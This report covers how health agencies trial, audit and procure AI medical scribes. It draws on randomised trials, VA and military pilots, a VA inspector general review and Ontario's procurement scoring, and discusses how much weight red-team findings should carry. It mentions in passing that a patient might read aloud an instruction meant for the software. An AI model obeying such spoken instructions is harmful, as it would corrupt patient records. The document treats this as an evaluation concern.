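The sites and staff should resemble those the agency will eventually serve, including the difficult ones. Hospitals are often tempted to start with their most capable people. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-day pilot at McLeod Health, a seven-hospital system in the Carolinas. To control costs, McLeod admitted only doctors in the top 30% for documentation efficiency who weren't already using human scribes. It then analysed only those who used the AI scribe in more than 20% of visits.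 The 23 doctors in the analysis cut their time in notes by 28.3%. That result is a reasonable guide to what keen and efficient doctors can gain, but not to what everyone else would.

Without a comparison group, the agency can't tell whether a change came from the scribe, a quiet season or a new note template. Random assignment is the best way to form one. A hospital that has already bought licences for everyone can still randomise the order in which people receive them, which is called a stepped-wedge design. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes such a trial at UW Health in Wisconsin. The 24-week trial gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves, six weeks apart, and used those still waiting as the comparison group. A longer trial is more likely to include the period when the novelty has worn off and doctors check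 drafts less carefully.

An audit of the AI notes also needs doctors' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's own study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. A hospital that saw only the first figure would blame the AI scribe for errors that its doctors already make.

Patients have to agree to the recording, and staff should log every refusal. At UW Health, only 22 patients (0.08%) declined. Even at a rate that low, evaluators could learn little from the trial about visits for addiction or abuse if the refusals cluster there.

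Consent also determines what auditors can check. A doctor at Walter Reed, a large military hospital, tells patients that the recording won't be kept after the note is finished, according to the Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026). This protects privacy, but without the recording an auditor can't tell whether the note left out an allergy that the patient mentioned. The agency running a trial should ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings until the audit is over, so that auditors can compare them with both the AI draft and the note that the doctor signed.

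Staff and everyone else who reads the notes need a quick way to report errors during the trial. The doctor who signed a faulty note has already missed the error, so a pharmacist, the next doctor or a patient reading the note online may be the first to notice it.

The agency should decide before the trial what would make it pause. An injury caused by a faulty note is an obvious trigger. For less dramatic errors, the agency could audit 100 random drafts a week and pause if six or more contain a serious error. If errors are independent, a scribe with a true serious-error rate of 2%, which the 500-note acceptance plan treated as good, has about a 9% chance of triggering a pause within six weeks. A scribe with an unacceptable 5% rate has about a 95% chance. Federal trials particularly need a written rule because M-25-21 lets a small pilot begin before full testing is complete.

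### How staff use the tool

A red team can show that an AI scribe invents findings, but not whether a doctor would catch them. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the call will probably delete that section, but one who signs twelve notes at the end of the day may not.

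Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch four in five of them, so 1% of signed notes are wrong. If the drafts stay the same but doctors come to trust them and catch only half the errors, 2.5% of signed notes will be wrong. A fixed test of the drafts would show no change. The agency can measure this only by auditing signed notes against recordings, early in the trial and again near the end. The share of text that doctors edit is easier to measure, but a fall could mean that the drafts are better or that doctors are reading less carefully.

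Trials also expose problems with how a product fits into a hospital. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes an implementation phase that the Wisconsin team ran before randomising anyone. During that phase, the share of diagnosis codes with supporting evidence in the note fell from 79% to 35%. The hospital's old note template had displayed the diagnoses a doctor had entered, as a reminder to document the evidence, but the template for the AI notes didn't. A revised template restored the earlier accuracy. Even the best red team would probably have missed this problem if it had tested the scribe outside the hospital's record system. Professional coders spent almost 600 hours checking diagnoses by hand in that phase, which gives some idea of how much work a serious audit takes.

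At McLeod, doctors saw more established patients and billed slightly more of these visits at a higher level of complexity. Frost and colleagues projected that these changes would bring in another $2,629 per clinician per month. The scribe may have recorded work that doctors had always done but never documented, or it may have made ordinary visits look more complicated. A public insurer would want to know which before paying the bills.

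The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advises hospitals to treat the length of a note as a warning sign rather than proof of quality, because extra detail takes time to review and can bury the important facts.

### Rare errors and deliberate misuse

Suppose one note in 5,000 contains a dangerous error, such as a tenfold overdose. A trial that produces 10,000 notes will contain two of these on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that it contains none:

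(1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ e^−2 ≈ 0.135

Even if the notes are there, an audit of 500 random notes has only a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them, assuming the errors are independent. The next table gives the chance for other error rates and audit sizes.

| True rate of the error | 500 notes audited | 2,000 notes audited | 10,000 notes audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
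| 1 in 500 | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 9.5% | 33% | 86% |

The agency would have to audit about 15,000 notes to have a 95% chance of including an error that occurs once in 5,000 notes. Comparing the scribe with doctors would take a much larger audit. If doctors made such errors in 1 of every 5,000 notes and the scribe in 2, auditors would need to read about 118,000 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial of a scribe has come close to that size, yet a large health system would encounter the error regularly. The veterans' system was approaching 400,000 recorded visits in June 2026, which would mean about 80 dangerous notes at a rate of 1 in 5,000.

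Targeting the audit at visits where errors are more likely improves the chance of finding a dangerous one. In Fox and colleagues' study, errors were concentrated in several areas, including allergy and medication information. If all the dangerous errors fall in the quarter of visits that involve a change of drug, auditing 500 of those visits has a 33% chance of including one, compared with 9.5% for 500 random visits. The agency must then reweight the result before quoting an overall rate.

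Field trials also rarely reveal deliberate misuse, because most people in them are trying to get through an ordinary appointment. Perhaps one patient in many thousands would give a false history to get opioids, or read aloud an instruction meant for the software. A red team can try both in its first hour. Six uneventful weeks in a clinic therefore do not refute a confirmed red-team finding that the system can be manipulated.

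### Randomised trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the largest randomised trial of individual clinicians so far, run at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). From November 2024 to early January 2025, researchers assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a rival called Nabla or to their usual way of working. Doctors with access to a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. Those assigned Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The change for DAX was 1.7%, which is compatible with no effect. Both scribe groups reported somewhat lower task load and exhaustion.

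The Wisconsin clinicians used their scribe, made by Abridge, much more often, in a median of 71% of notes. After excluding implausible outliers, Afshar and Baumann found that the clinicians spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. A reduction in work outside normal hours was statistically significant only with the outliers included. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% before they had the scribe to 35.4% afterwards. The hospital and a federal research grant funded the trial, and the supplier contributed nothing. However, clinicians had to be willing to use the technology. In addition, 98.1% of visits were with patients who preferred English, so the results provide little evidence about clinics that depend on interpreters.

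These trials provide good evidence that scribes can reduce strain on clinicians, but the evidence that they save time is weaker. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of time savings as low, and its pooled estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase in time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes modest savings in a much larger, non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues who didn't use one.

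Neither randomised trial was designed to measure an error rate. Doctors at UCLA rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and their ratings averaged 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, which the researchers describe as "occasionally". The researchers also recorded one mild adverse event, but with two months of data and so few visits involving a scribe, this is weak reassurance about serious harm.

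In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann report quality scores for 7,966 randomly chosen notes. An AI judge appears to have done the scoring, since their materials list one for this purpose. Accuracy averaged 4.44, apparently out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. The average is high, but with that much spread, some notes must have scored below 3. A buyer would want to know how many did and what was wrong with them.

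### Satisfied staff as evidence of accuracy

Agencies often report a trial through a survey of the people who took part. Critics object that staff satisfaction is weak evidence that notes are accurate, and studies of time savings support them. Doctors should find it easier to judge their own time than to notice what a note leaves out, yet they often misjudge it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 doctors in which 86.5% believed that a scribe had cut their documentation time, but that belief had no overall association with the measured change. In another pilot, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while note-writing time in the system logs fell by 13.6 minutes a day. The two figures cover somewhat different people and tasks, so part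 of the gap may not be misjudgement.

Accuracy is harder to judge because a reader can easily miss what a note leaves out. A doctor may also like a scribe for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so the scribe may not have caused the whole improvement, and lower burnout would not show that the notes were accurate. Clinicians could be pleased with a scribe even though unedited drafts from the same kind of product scored below human notes on accuracy and thoroughness in the veterans' comparison, as Federal Practitioner reported.

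Staff opinion still has some value as evidence. The doctor was in the room and may remember a nod or other gesture that no recording contains. Surveys can also turn up faults if they include questions about them, as UCLA's did. An agency should treat a clinician's report of a specific error much as it would a red-team finding, by checking it and acting on it. But neither an absence of complaints nor a high satisfaction score can establish a low error rate. A better survey would have the doctor check a random note from the same day line by line, though an independent auditor should still look at some of the notes.

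### The military's trial

The Defense Health Agency, a partner in the Pentagon's red-team pilot, tested an AI scribe called the Clinical AI Agent from 31 October to 11 December 2025. The agency offered the tool to about 400 clinicians across Madigan Army Medical Center in Washington state, the naval medical centers at Camp Lejeune and Portsmouth, and Wilford Hall, an outpatient surgical center in San Antonio. Patients had to give verbal consent, and clinicians had to review and sign every note.

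The agency's published results are almost entirely opinion. It gathered feedback through a "brief survey", town hall meetings and site visits, and called the response "overwhelmingly positive". Saniah Fatemi, who managed the rollout, said that clinicians needed significantly less time to finish notes, but gave no figure. The public accounts contain no error rate, no mention of a comparison group or an audit of notes, and no count of how many of the 400 used the tool regularly.

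Deployment across the military began in February 2026, about two months after the trial ended, according to Defense Healthcare Management Systems' *DOD Healthcare Management System Modernization*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care* later reported that the tool was available at military treatment facilities worldwide.

The only public figure for accuracy comes from an article about Walter Reed, in which the agency quoted the three heaviest users among 228 clinicians. One of them, an internist, called the notes "about 90 percent accurate" and adjusted only minor things. It isn't clear what the 90% refers to. If it refers to sentences, a note as long as those in Asgari and colleagues' study would contain about three faulty ones. Another user said the tool occasionally failed to produce a note. These remarks are useful, but the three heaviest users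 are a very unrepresentative sample of the 228 clinicians.

No public record appears to link the choice of this product to the 2024 red-team pilot. The agency's announcements, the program office's summary and GovCIO's report don't mention the pilot. The pilot didn't test a scribe, so its findings would have been only a starting point. Officials may have used them internally, but outsiders can't tell whether they affected the tool that military doctors now use.

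### The veterans' pilot

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) planned a more ambitious evaluation. In GovCIO Media & Research's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*, Evan Carey, who then led VA's National AI Institute, said its measures would include user acceptance testing, veterans' trust in their care, clinicians' workload and the tool's overall performance. Charles Worthington, VA's chief AI officer, said structured pilots would help VA decide what to buy. The pilot began at ten medical centers in October 2025. ABC15's *VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic* reported that VA was testing several products.

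Published results are again mostly about satisfaction. *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025), a Military.com article, reports that 71% of the 75 veterans VA surveyed had no concerns about the technology. It also says the pilot involved more than 800,000 veterans over six months, which is hard to believe because the tool had launched two months earlier. The figure may count everyone the pilot sites serve.

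VA quickly hired Rise8 and Thoughtworks to extend the system to more than 130 medical centers. ExecutiveBiz's *Rise8, Thoughtworks Secure VA Contract to Support Ambient Scribe AI Rollout* cites Rise8's claim that the pilot had shown strong approval and lighter workloads, but Rise8 was being paid to expand the system. In *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, Robles (2026) reported in mid-September that the department wanted an enterprise-wide contract. Eight days later, Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that VA had selected Abridge under such a contract.

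VA audits the notes that AI scribes write. In *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, Chuck Ritter of Abridge, one of the suppliers, said that a national VA team checks a sample for quality and consistently ranks Abridge first. More importantly than Ritter's interest in the result, a product can rank first and still make too many errors. The audit's method and error rates don't appear to be public, so other agencies can't learn from the largest scribe rollout in American public healthcare.

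VA has faced a similar criticism before. It tried human scribes at 11 medical centers from 2020 to 2022, and GAO's *Additional Action Needed to Assess the Medical Scribe Pilot* (2022) called for an assessment of whether VA could expand the pilot. GAO recorded that VA did not set criteria for that decision until June 2023, almost a year after the pilot ended. An agency should set such criteria before a trial starts, when nobody has a result to defend.

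### The inspector general's report

VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found a larger gap outside the scribe programme. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published on 11 June 2026, examined VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general chat tools that VA staff are allowed to use with patient information. Clinicians paste in clinical details and an instruction, and the tool drafts text that they can copy into the patient's record.

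VA has no way to measure how often they do this, so the inspectors looked at an application where staff share their prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Staff chose what to share, so the proportions may not match everyday use. Interest was high, with 10,997 active users in 90 days on one online forum about VA GPT. VA offered training and tips but didn't evaluate the prompts or their output. One of VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

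VA had labelled the ambient scribe high-impact, so M-25-21 required testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route for remedies or appeals, and feedback from users and the public. VA had not labelled the chat tools high-impact, so none of these safeguards was mandatory for them, even though most of the clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, including entries for a patient's record.

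One of the leaders defended their approach by saying that official guidance was to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG accepted that this was consistent with M-25-21, but pointed out that the same memo requires safeguards proportionate to the risk. The inspectors' argument is stronger, because if safeguards depend on a product's name instead of its use, a doctor can avoid all those on the scribe by pasting a transcript into Copilot.

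The report's most troubling finding for anyone running a field trial is that VA couldn't identify which records AI had helped to write. If a prompt turned out to produce wrong doses, nobody could find the affected patients. The system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in any of them. Harm from AI could still have gone unrecorded, because the form had no category for AI and a manager who recorded a medication error might not know that software had drafted the note.

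VA's patient safety center had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision, and the center's AI lead reported only one meeting with the office responsible for digital health. The inspectors were worried enough to publish VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in January as an early warning, before they had finished their work. VA then gave the patient safety center a seat on a committee that assesses AI and began planning the new category.

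The final report recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and include AI risks in its existing safety programmes. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two outright, with a target of April 2027 for all three. The report documents missing safeguards but doesn't identify any patient harmed by the tools. Because there was no way to trace the notes, the inspectors would have been unlikely to find one even if harm had occurred.

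The military uses the same error-reporting system, so its hospitals presumably also lacked an AI category when they began deploying scribes in February. The tracing problem can also spoil a trial's comparison group. If doctors without a scribe are drafting notes with a chat tool and not reporting it, auditors will be comparing one AI with another while believing that the comparison notes were written without AI. Before the first visit, a hospital should set up its record system to label every note that AI helped to draft with the product and version, and ask clinicians in both groups to declare any text they paste in from elsewhere.

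## Deciding how much the red-team results should count

A contracting officer choosing an AI scribe for a hospital network may have to reach one decision from a red-team report, a score on a fixed test, several certificates and an audit from a field trial. These can conflict. For example, the scribe may have passed the fixed test and pleased the doctors, while a nurse has shown that it sometimes puts one patient's allergy in another patient's note.

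### Five ways to use a finding

The agency first has to choose where a red-team result will enter the decision.

| Use | Effect on the decision | Suitable results |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The product is out, whatever its other scores | A confirmed severe failure against a written requirement |
| Scored factor | The bidder gains or loses points | Failure rates on assigned cases, with equal testing of every bid |
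| Contract condition | The supplier must fix the fault, meet a limit or accept a lower payment | A serious fault that the supplier can probably correct |
| Guide to further testing | The agency adds cases to a fixed test or to the audit of a field trial | Any plausible finding, including one that nobody has reproduced yet |
| Background | Staff know about it, but it doesn't affect the result | Old or vague findings, or findings about another version |

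A supplier can make up for lost points with a low price or a pleasant interface, but not for failing a gate. An agency that makes patient safety 10% of the score, with no minimum, has agreed in advance to accept less safety in exchange for strengths elsewhere.

The agency can use one finding in several ways. For example, if a crowd discovers before the competition that AI scribes record withdrawn treatments as given, the network can add such cases to its fixed test. If the leading bid then shows the same fault, the network can make a fix a condition of the contract. A total reported without the number of attempts, such as the Pentagon's 800 findings, is useful only as background.

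### How far a result should change the agency's mind

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier the result is from an unacceptable product than from an acceptable one. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of product would produce the result equally often, the ratio is 1 and the result tells the agency nothing, however alarming it sounds. The agency updates its opinion by multiplying:

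odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if unacceptable ÷ chance if acceptable)

Suppose the network estimates from its market research that a scribe has a 30% chance of being unacceptable, perhaps because its serious error rate is 5% or more. A red team then reports serious findings. Assume that red teams report such findings for 90% of unacceptable scribes and 70% of acceptable ones. Out of 100 scribes like this one, 27 of the 30 unacceptable ones and 49 of the 70 acceptable ones would have serious findings. A scribe with serious findings therefore has a 27 in 76 chance of being unacceptable, or about 36%.

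Suppose the scribe instead fails a fixed test that 80% of unacceptable products and 10% of acceptable ones fail. Out of the same 100 scribes, 24 unacceptable and 7 acceptable ones fail, so the chance that a scribe that fails is unacceptable is 24 in 31, or about 77%.

| Result | Chance if unacceptable | Chance if acceptable | Chance afterwards that the product is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious red-team findings | 90% | 70% | 36% |
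| No serious red-team findings | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Fails the fixed test | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Passes the fixed test | 20% | 90% | 9% |

These percentages are invented, but a determined crowd does find something wrong with almost any product built on an LLM. All six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed found problems. A serious finding is therefore less surprising than buyers may think.

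In this example, a clean red-team report changes the estimated chance that the product is unacceptable more than a bad report does, lowering it from 30% to 12.5%. This assumes the crowd would find faults in 90% of unacceptable products. If hurried testers would find nothing in 40% of unacceptable products and 60% of acceptable ones, a clean report lowers the chance only to 22%.

The agency can get stronger evidence from the same exercise by counting a narrower category than "serious findings". Suppose it counts only drug errors that recur in at least three of ten replays of an ordinary visit. If half of unacceptable products and 5% of acceptable ones have such an error, finding one raises the probability that the product is unacceptable from 30% to 81%, slightly more than failing the fixed test does. It would therefore be a mistake to rank red teaming permanently above or below fixed tests.

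Multiplying the ratios from two results is correct only if the results are independent once the product's true quality is known. If the scribe had serious findings and also failed the fixed test, multiplying would give about an 82% chance that it is unacceptable. But if the agency built the test from the crowd's findings, one fault may have caused both results, and multiplying would count it twice.

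The hardest part is choosing the percentages, because there seem to be no published figures on how often good and bad clinical products produce serious findings. An agency can start with its clinicians' estimates, try a range of values, and keep records that compare red-team results with later audits. If a small change in an estimate changes the decision, the agency needs more evidence.

### When one failure is enough

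The 36% figure is about whether the whole product is unacceptable, which is a broader question than whether it breached the particular requirement being checked at a gate.

Suppose the solicitation requires that a scribe never put one patient's information in another patient's note. A product that does so is unacceptable by definition, so an acceptable product could appear to fail only through a mistake, such as a grader misreading the note or a tester using the wrong version. If testers would confirm the failure in 40% of unacceptable products and wrongly confirm it in 1% of acceptable ones, a single confirmed case raises the probability that the product is unacceptable from 30% to about 94%, almost regardless of the number of other findings.

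Passing the gate is much weaker evidence. With the same figures, a product in which nobody finds the failure still has about a 21% chance of being unacceptable, so the agency also needs the fixed test.

Because the case rests on so little evidence, staff should reproduce the failure on the version in the bid, and both masked graders should agree that it breaches the requirement.

The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. If deploying an unacceptable scribe would be nine times as harmful as turning away an acceptable one, the agency should accept a product only when the chance that it is unacceptable is below 10%. An untested scribe with a 30% chance of being unacceptable is already well above that threshold, so a red-team report that raises the chance to 36% doesn't change the decision. The same report could change the decision for a product that starts at 9%.

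A gate against every critical error would be a bad rule. If a scribe makes a critical error once in 1,000 attempts, a crowd making 2,000 attempts has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. Such a gate would stop most products if the exercise were long enough, and the outcome would depend on how many hours of testing the agency could afford. Gates work better for failures that a supplier can prevent by design, such as mixing up patients or adding a physical examination to the note of a telephone call. For errors that occur occasionally and unpredictably, the agency needs to set a maximum error rate and check it with an acceptance plan like the one for 500 notes.

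### How Ontario scored its AI scribes

Ontario had test results showing errors in every AI scribe it approved, but gave them almost no weight in the decision. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on 12 May, describes the procurement. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran it to choose suppliers for an approved list from which doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and others could buy. The agency consulted the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the province's medical association. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the arrangement took effect on 27 April 2025 for three years. Health providers may still buy a scribe that isn't on the list.

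In the first stage, suppliers declared that their products met certain requirements. Those that did moved on to a second stage, where they needed 371 of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls, other than the documents below | 63 | 45 |
| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
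| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside audit of security controls | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up 4% of the score and presence in Ontario 30%. No criterion had its own minimum, so a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy, bias and everything to do with security and still have reached 407 of the 530 points, above the 371 needed to pass. A bidder with no presence in Ontario would have lost 159 points and needed full marks on everything else to pass. Local presence was therefore nearly a requirement, while inaccurate notes alone could not have kept out the average approved supplier.

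The accuracy test used two simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Every supplier received the same recordings, ran them through its scribe and sent back the resulting notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed the notes.

All 20 approved scribes made at least one kind of error. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented content, including referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes contained the phrase "no masses found", or recorded that the patient was anxious, when the conversation had covered neither subject. Seventeen scribes missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six did so in both, which implies that 23 of the 40 notes had this fault.

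Two conversations are too few to show that a scribe is good. A scribe that fails 20% of conversations passes both 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Suppose an unacceptable scribe fails at that rate and an acceptable one fails 2% of conversations. If a scribe has a 30% chance of being unacceptable, passing both conversations lowers that chance only to 22%, but failing at least one raises it to about 80%. Such a test is much better at identifying a bad scribe than at confirming a good one, so it was odd to give its failures so little weight.

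This calculation applies to serious errors. Checking for any inaccuracy at all couldn't help Supply Ontario choose among these 20 products, because all of them had at least one. Checking for a wrong drug is more useful, because rejecting the products that made that error would have left up to eight suppliers. That is probably enough for a competition, although some of the eight may have avoided the error by luck.

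The suppliers also generated the notes unobserved. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but Auditor General of Ontario Shelley Spence pointed out that a supplier could have altered the notes or processed the recordings several times. If a scribe fails 20% of the time and the supplier submits the best of three tries at each recording, the scribe's chance of passing on both recordings rises from 64% to 98%. Spence doesn't accuse any supplier of this. A live demonstration would have removed the doubt at little cost.

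Supply Ontario also relied on suppliers' word about security. Eleven of the 20 provided none of the accepted outside security reports or certificates, and five provided no threat or privacy assessments. The bidding rules let suppliers give a date for supplying documents instead. All 20 declared that they had the necessary paperwork, so the declaration has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps distinguish suppliers that had the paperwork from those that didn't. Supply Ontario tells prospective users that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification", which is hard to reconcile with the audit. When a supplier did submit a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and noted any exceptions, but didn't check whether it covered the expected controls for AI risks. On bias, suppliers only had to describe their procedures.

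Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the audit's conclusions. In a Canadian Press story that CJME published, he said that the errors had arisen only during testing, that doctors always review the notes, and that scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week. Spence replied that the tools were in use, including at a recent appointment with her own doctor, whom she had asked to check the transcript.

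Crawford is right that an error in a simulated visit harms nobody. But the products that made these errors went on to the approved list, and a test before purchase is meant to find errors before patients are involved. The promised review is also weaker than it sounds, because OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

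Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more points, saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them appropriate weight. That would be reasonable if someone had verified that suppliers met the mandatory criteria, but suppliers had only attested that they did. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, which may matter more than the weights, but it mentioned minimums for security and privacy and not for accuracy. It also agreed to require bias test results and said it would "consider" live demonstrations. All current scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 report.

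The list has since grown to 29 suppliers. In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, Giancola and Vescera reported that ADGScribe, an approved product, advertised praise from two doctors they couldn't find in any Canadian register. The company didn't answer their questions. The health minister's office told them that about 5,000 physicians were using AI scribes and that it knew of no patient harm. That is limited reassurance if nobody records whether AI contributed to a medical error, as is the case at the VA. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, wants every supplier to reapply.

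### Legal limits on US buyers

A US agency could probably also have given accuracy 4% of the score. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026) gives officials "broad discretion" to choose the evaluation factors and their relative importance. They must consider quality in every competition and, with a narrow exception, price. The rules are stricter about what officials announce and how they apply it.

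The solicitation has to list every factor that will affect the award, with its relative importance, and state whether the non-price factors together matter more than price, less than price or about the same. Officials may use colours, adjectives or numbers as ratings, and they don't have to disclose the rating method. An agency could therefore announce, without publishing a points table, that clinical safety, including the results of adversarial testing by the government, is the most important factor after price.

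After that, evaluators may use only the announced factors. At the health department, only a formal amendment to the solicitation can change them, according to the HHS Acquisition Regulation's *315.204-5 Part IV*. GAO, which also hears many protests, has generally let evaluators consider matters that logically fall within a stated factor. For example, a wrong dose would easily fit under "clinical accuracy", but a political bias that a tester noticed probably wouldn't.

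The law firm Sheppard Mullin points out that two statutes require agencies to choose the best proposal "considering only cost or price and the other factors included in the solicitation." This basic limit doesn't depend on the substitute wording for Part 15 that the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) introduced.

The codified regulation forbids officials to favour one bidder over another. If two hundred clinicians red-team one supplier's AI scribe for an afternoon while a rival submits a report from its own staff, the losing supplier has an obvious complaint. Every bid should get the same testers, hours, instructions and graders. This is especially important when the results serve as a pass/fail gate, because testing one product for longer gives it more chances to fail.

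If the agency negotiates before choosing, the contracting officer must tell each bidder still in contention about its deficiencies and significant weaknesses, and let all of them submit a final revision. The officer will usually have to disclose a severe red-team failure. The bidder may then fix only the example it was shown, so the agency needs variants it hasn't disclosed. The agency also can't reveal one bidder's technical solution to another when explaining a failure. The substitute wording calls these exchanges "negotiations" instead of "discussions". Vernon Edwards, in *Competitive Negotiation Under The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, notes that a large body of protest law uses the older term and that the reason for the change is unclear.

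An evaluator may already have another hospital's red-team report on one bidder. If the report came from an earlier contract, the agency may be able to consider it as past performance, after weighing its age, relevance and source. During negotiations, the agency must let the bidder respond to any adverse information the bidder hasn't seen before. If the agency can't consider the report as past performance, it is safer to turn it into test cases and give them to every bidder.

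A losing bidder can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. GAO examines whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation, but doesn't score the bids again. A timely GAO protest usually halts the contract for up to 100 days while GAO decides.

The contract file must record the strengths, weaknesses and risks behind the evaluation. The official who picks the winner can use other people's analyses but must make the decision using their own independent judgement, so an outside firm that runs the red-teaming can't make it for them. The official must explain any trade-offs but doesn't have to quantify them. A likelihood calculation is therefore optional, though it may help show why one confirmed failure outweighed two hundred minor findings.

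Losing bidders may soon see more of this reasoning. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* describes rules proposed in June 2026 under which an agency could give a redacted evaluation and selection decision to a protester that seeks review above the contracting officer, and the protester could then add arguments. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) reports a 35-day target for these agency-level protests. Evaluators should write up a red-team failure assuming that the supplier's lawyer will read it.

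### Arguments for heavy and light weight

The public argument over Ontario concerned a small fixed test, but much of it also applies to red teaming. Spence made the main case for giving test results more weight. She wanted more points for accuracy, security and bias, and minimum scores that a bidder would have to meet regardless of its other scores.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, stressed independence more than the size of the score. They called independent verification the audit's most important recommendation and noted that physicians had been assured that the approved scribes met provincial requirements. Their argument favours a red-team exercise directed by the agency, since a supplier's own report would repeat the problem they describe. The argument is strongest for products that no regulator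 has examined.

Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that review by a clinician does not guarantee accuracy. If they are right, a dangerous draft deserves more weight than Crawford gave it, because doctors will not catch every one.

Will Falk, a health consultant in Toronto, is Ontario's best-known advocate of giving such results little weight. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he argued that the audit described tools from 2024, that everyone in the industry already knew these tools hallucinated, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will check the notes. He also warned that a harsh response could push doctors towards unmanaged consumer tools.

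The audit gives some support to the concern that a buyer who rejects every scribe may end up with less control over what its doctors use. It describes a hospital where, in September 2024, a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff.

The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a related argument about the risk of delay. Participants at a June meeting on health AI generally thought that investing too little in the technology was riskier than adopting it more widely, provided that safeguards kept up. The participants included executives from drug, insurance and technology companies as well as health organisations.

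The benefits of AI scribes are real, but promoters have sometimes overstated them. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* cites an OntarioMD claim that scribes cut time on paperwork by 70 to 90%. In the randomised trial at UCLA, the better of two scribes cut note-writing time by 9.5%. If testing delayed the scribes by a few months, doctors would therefore lose less time than OntarioMD's figure suggests.

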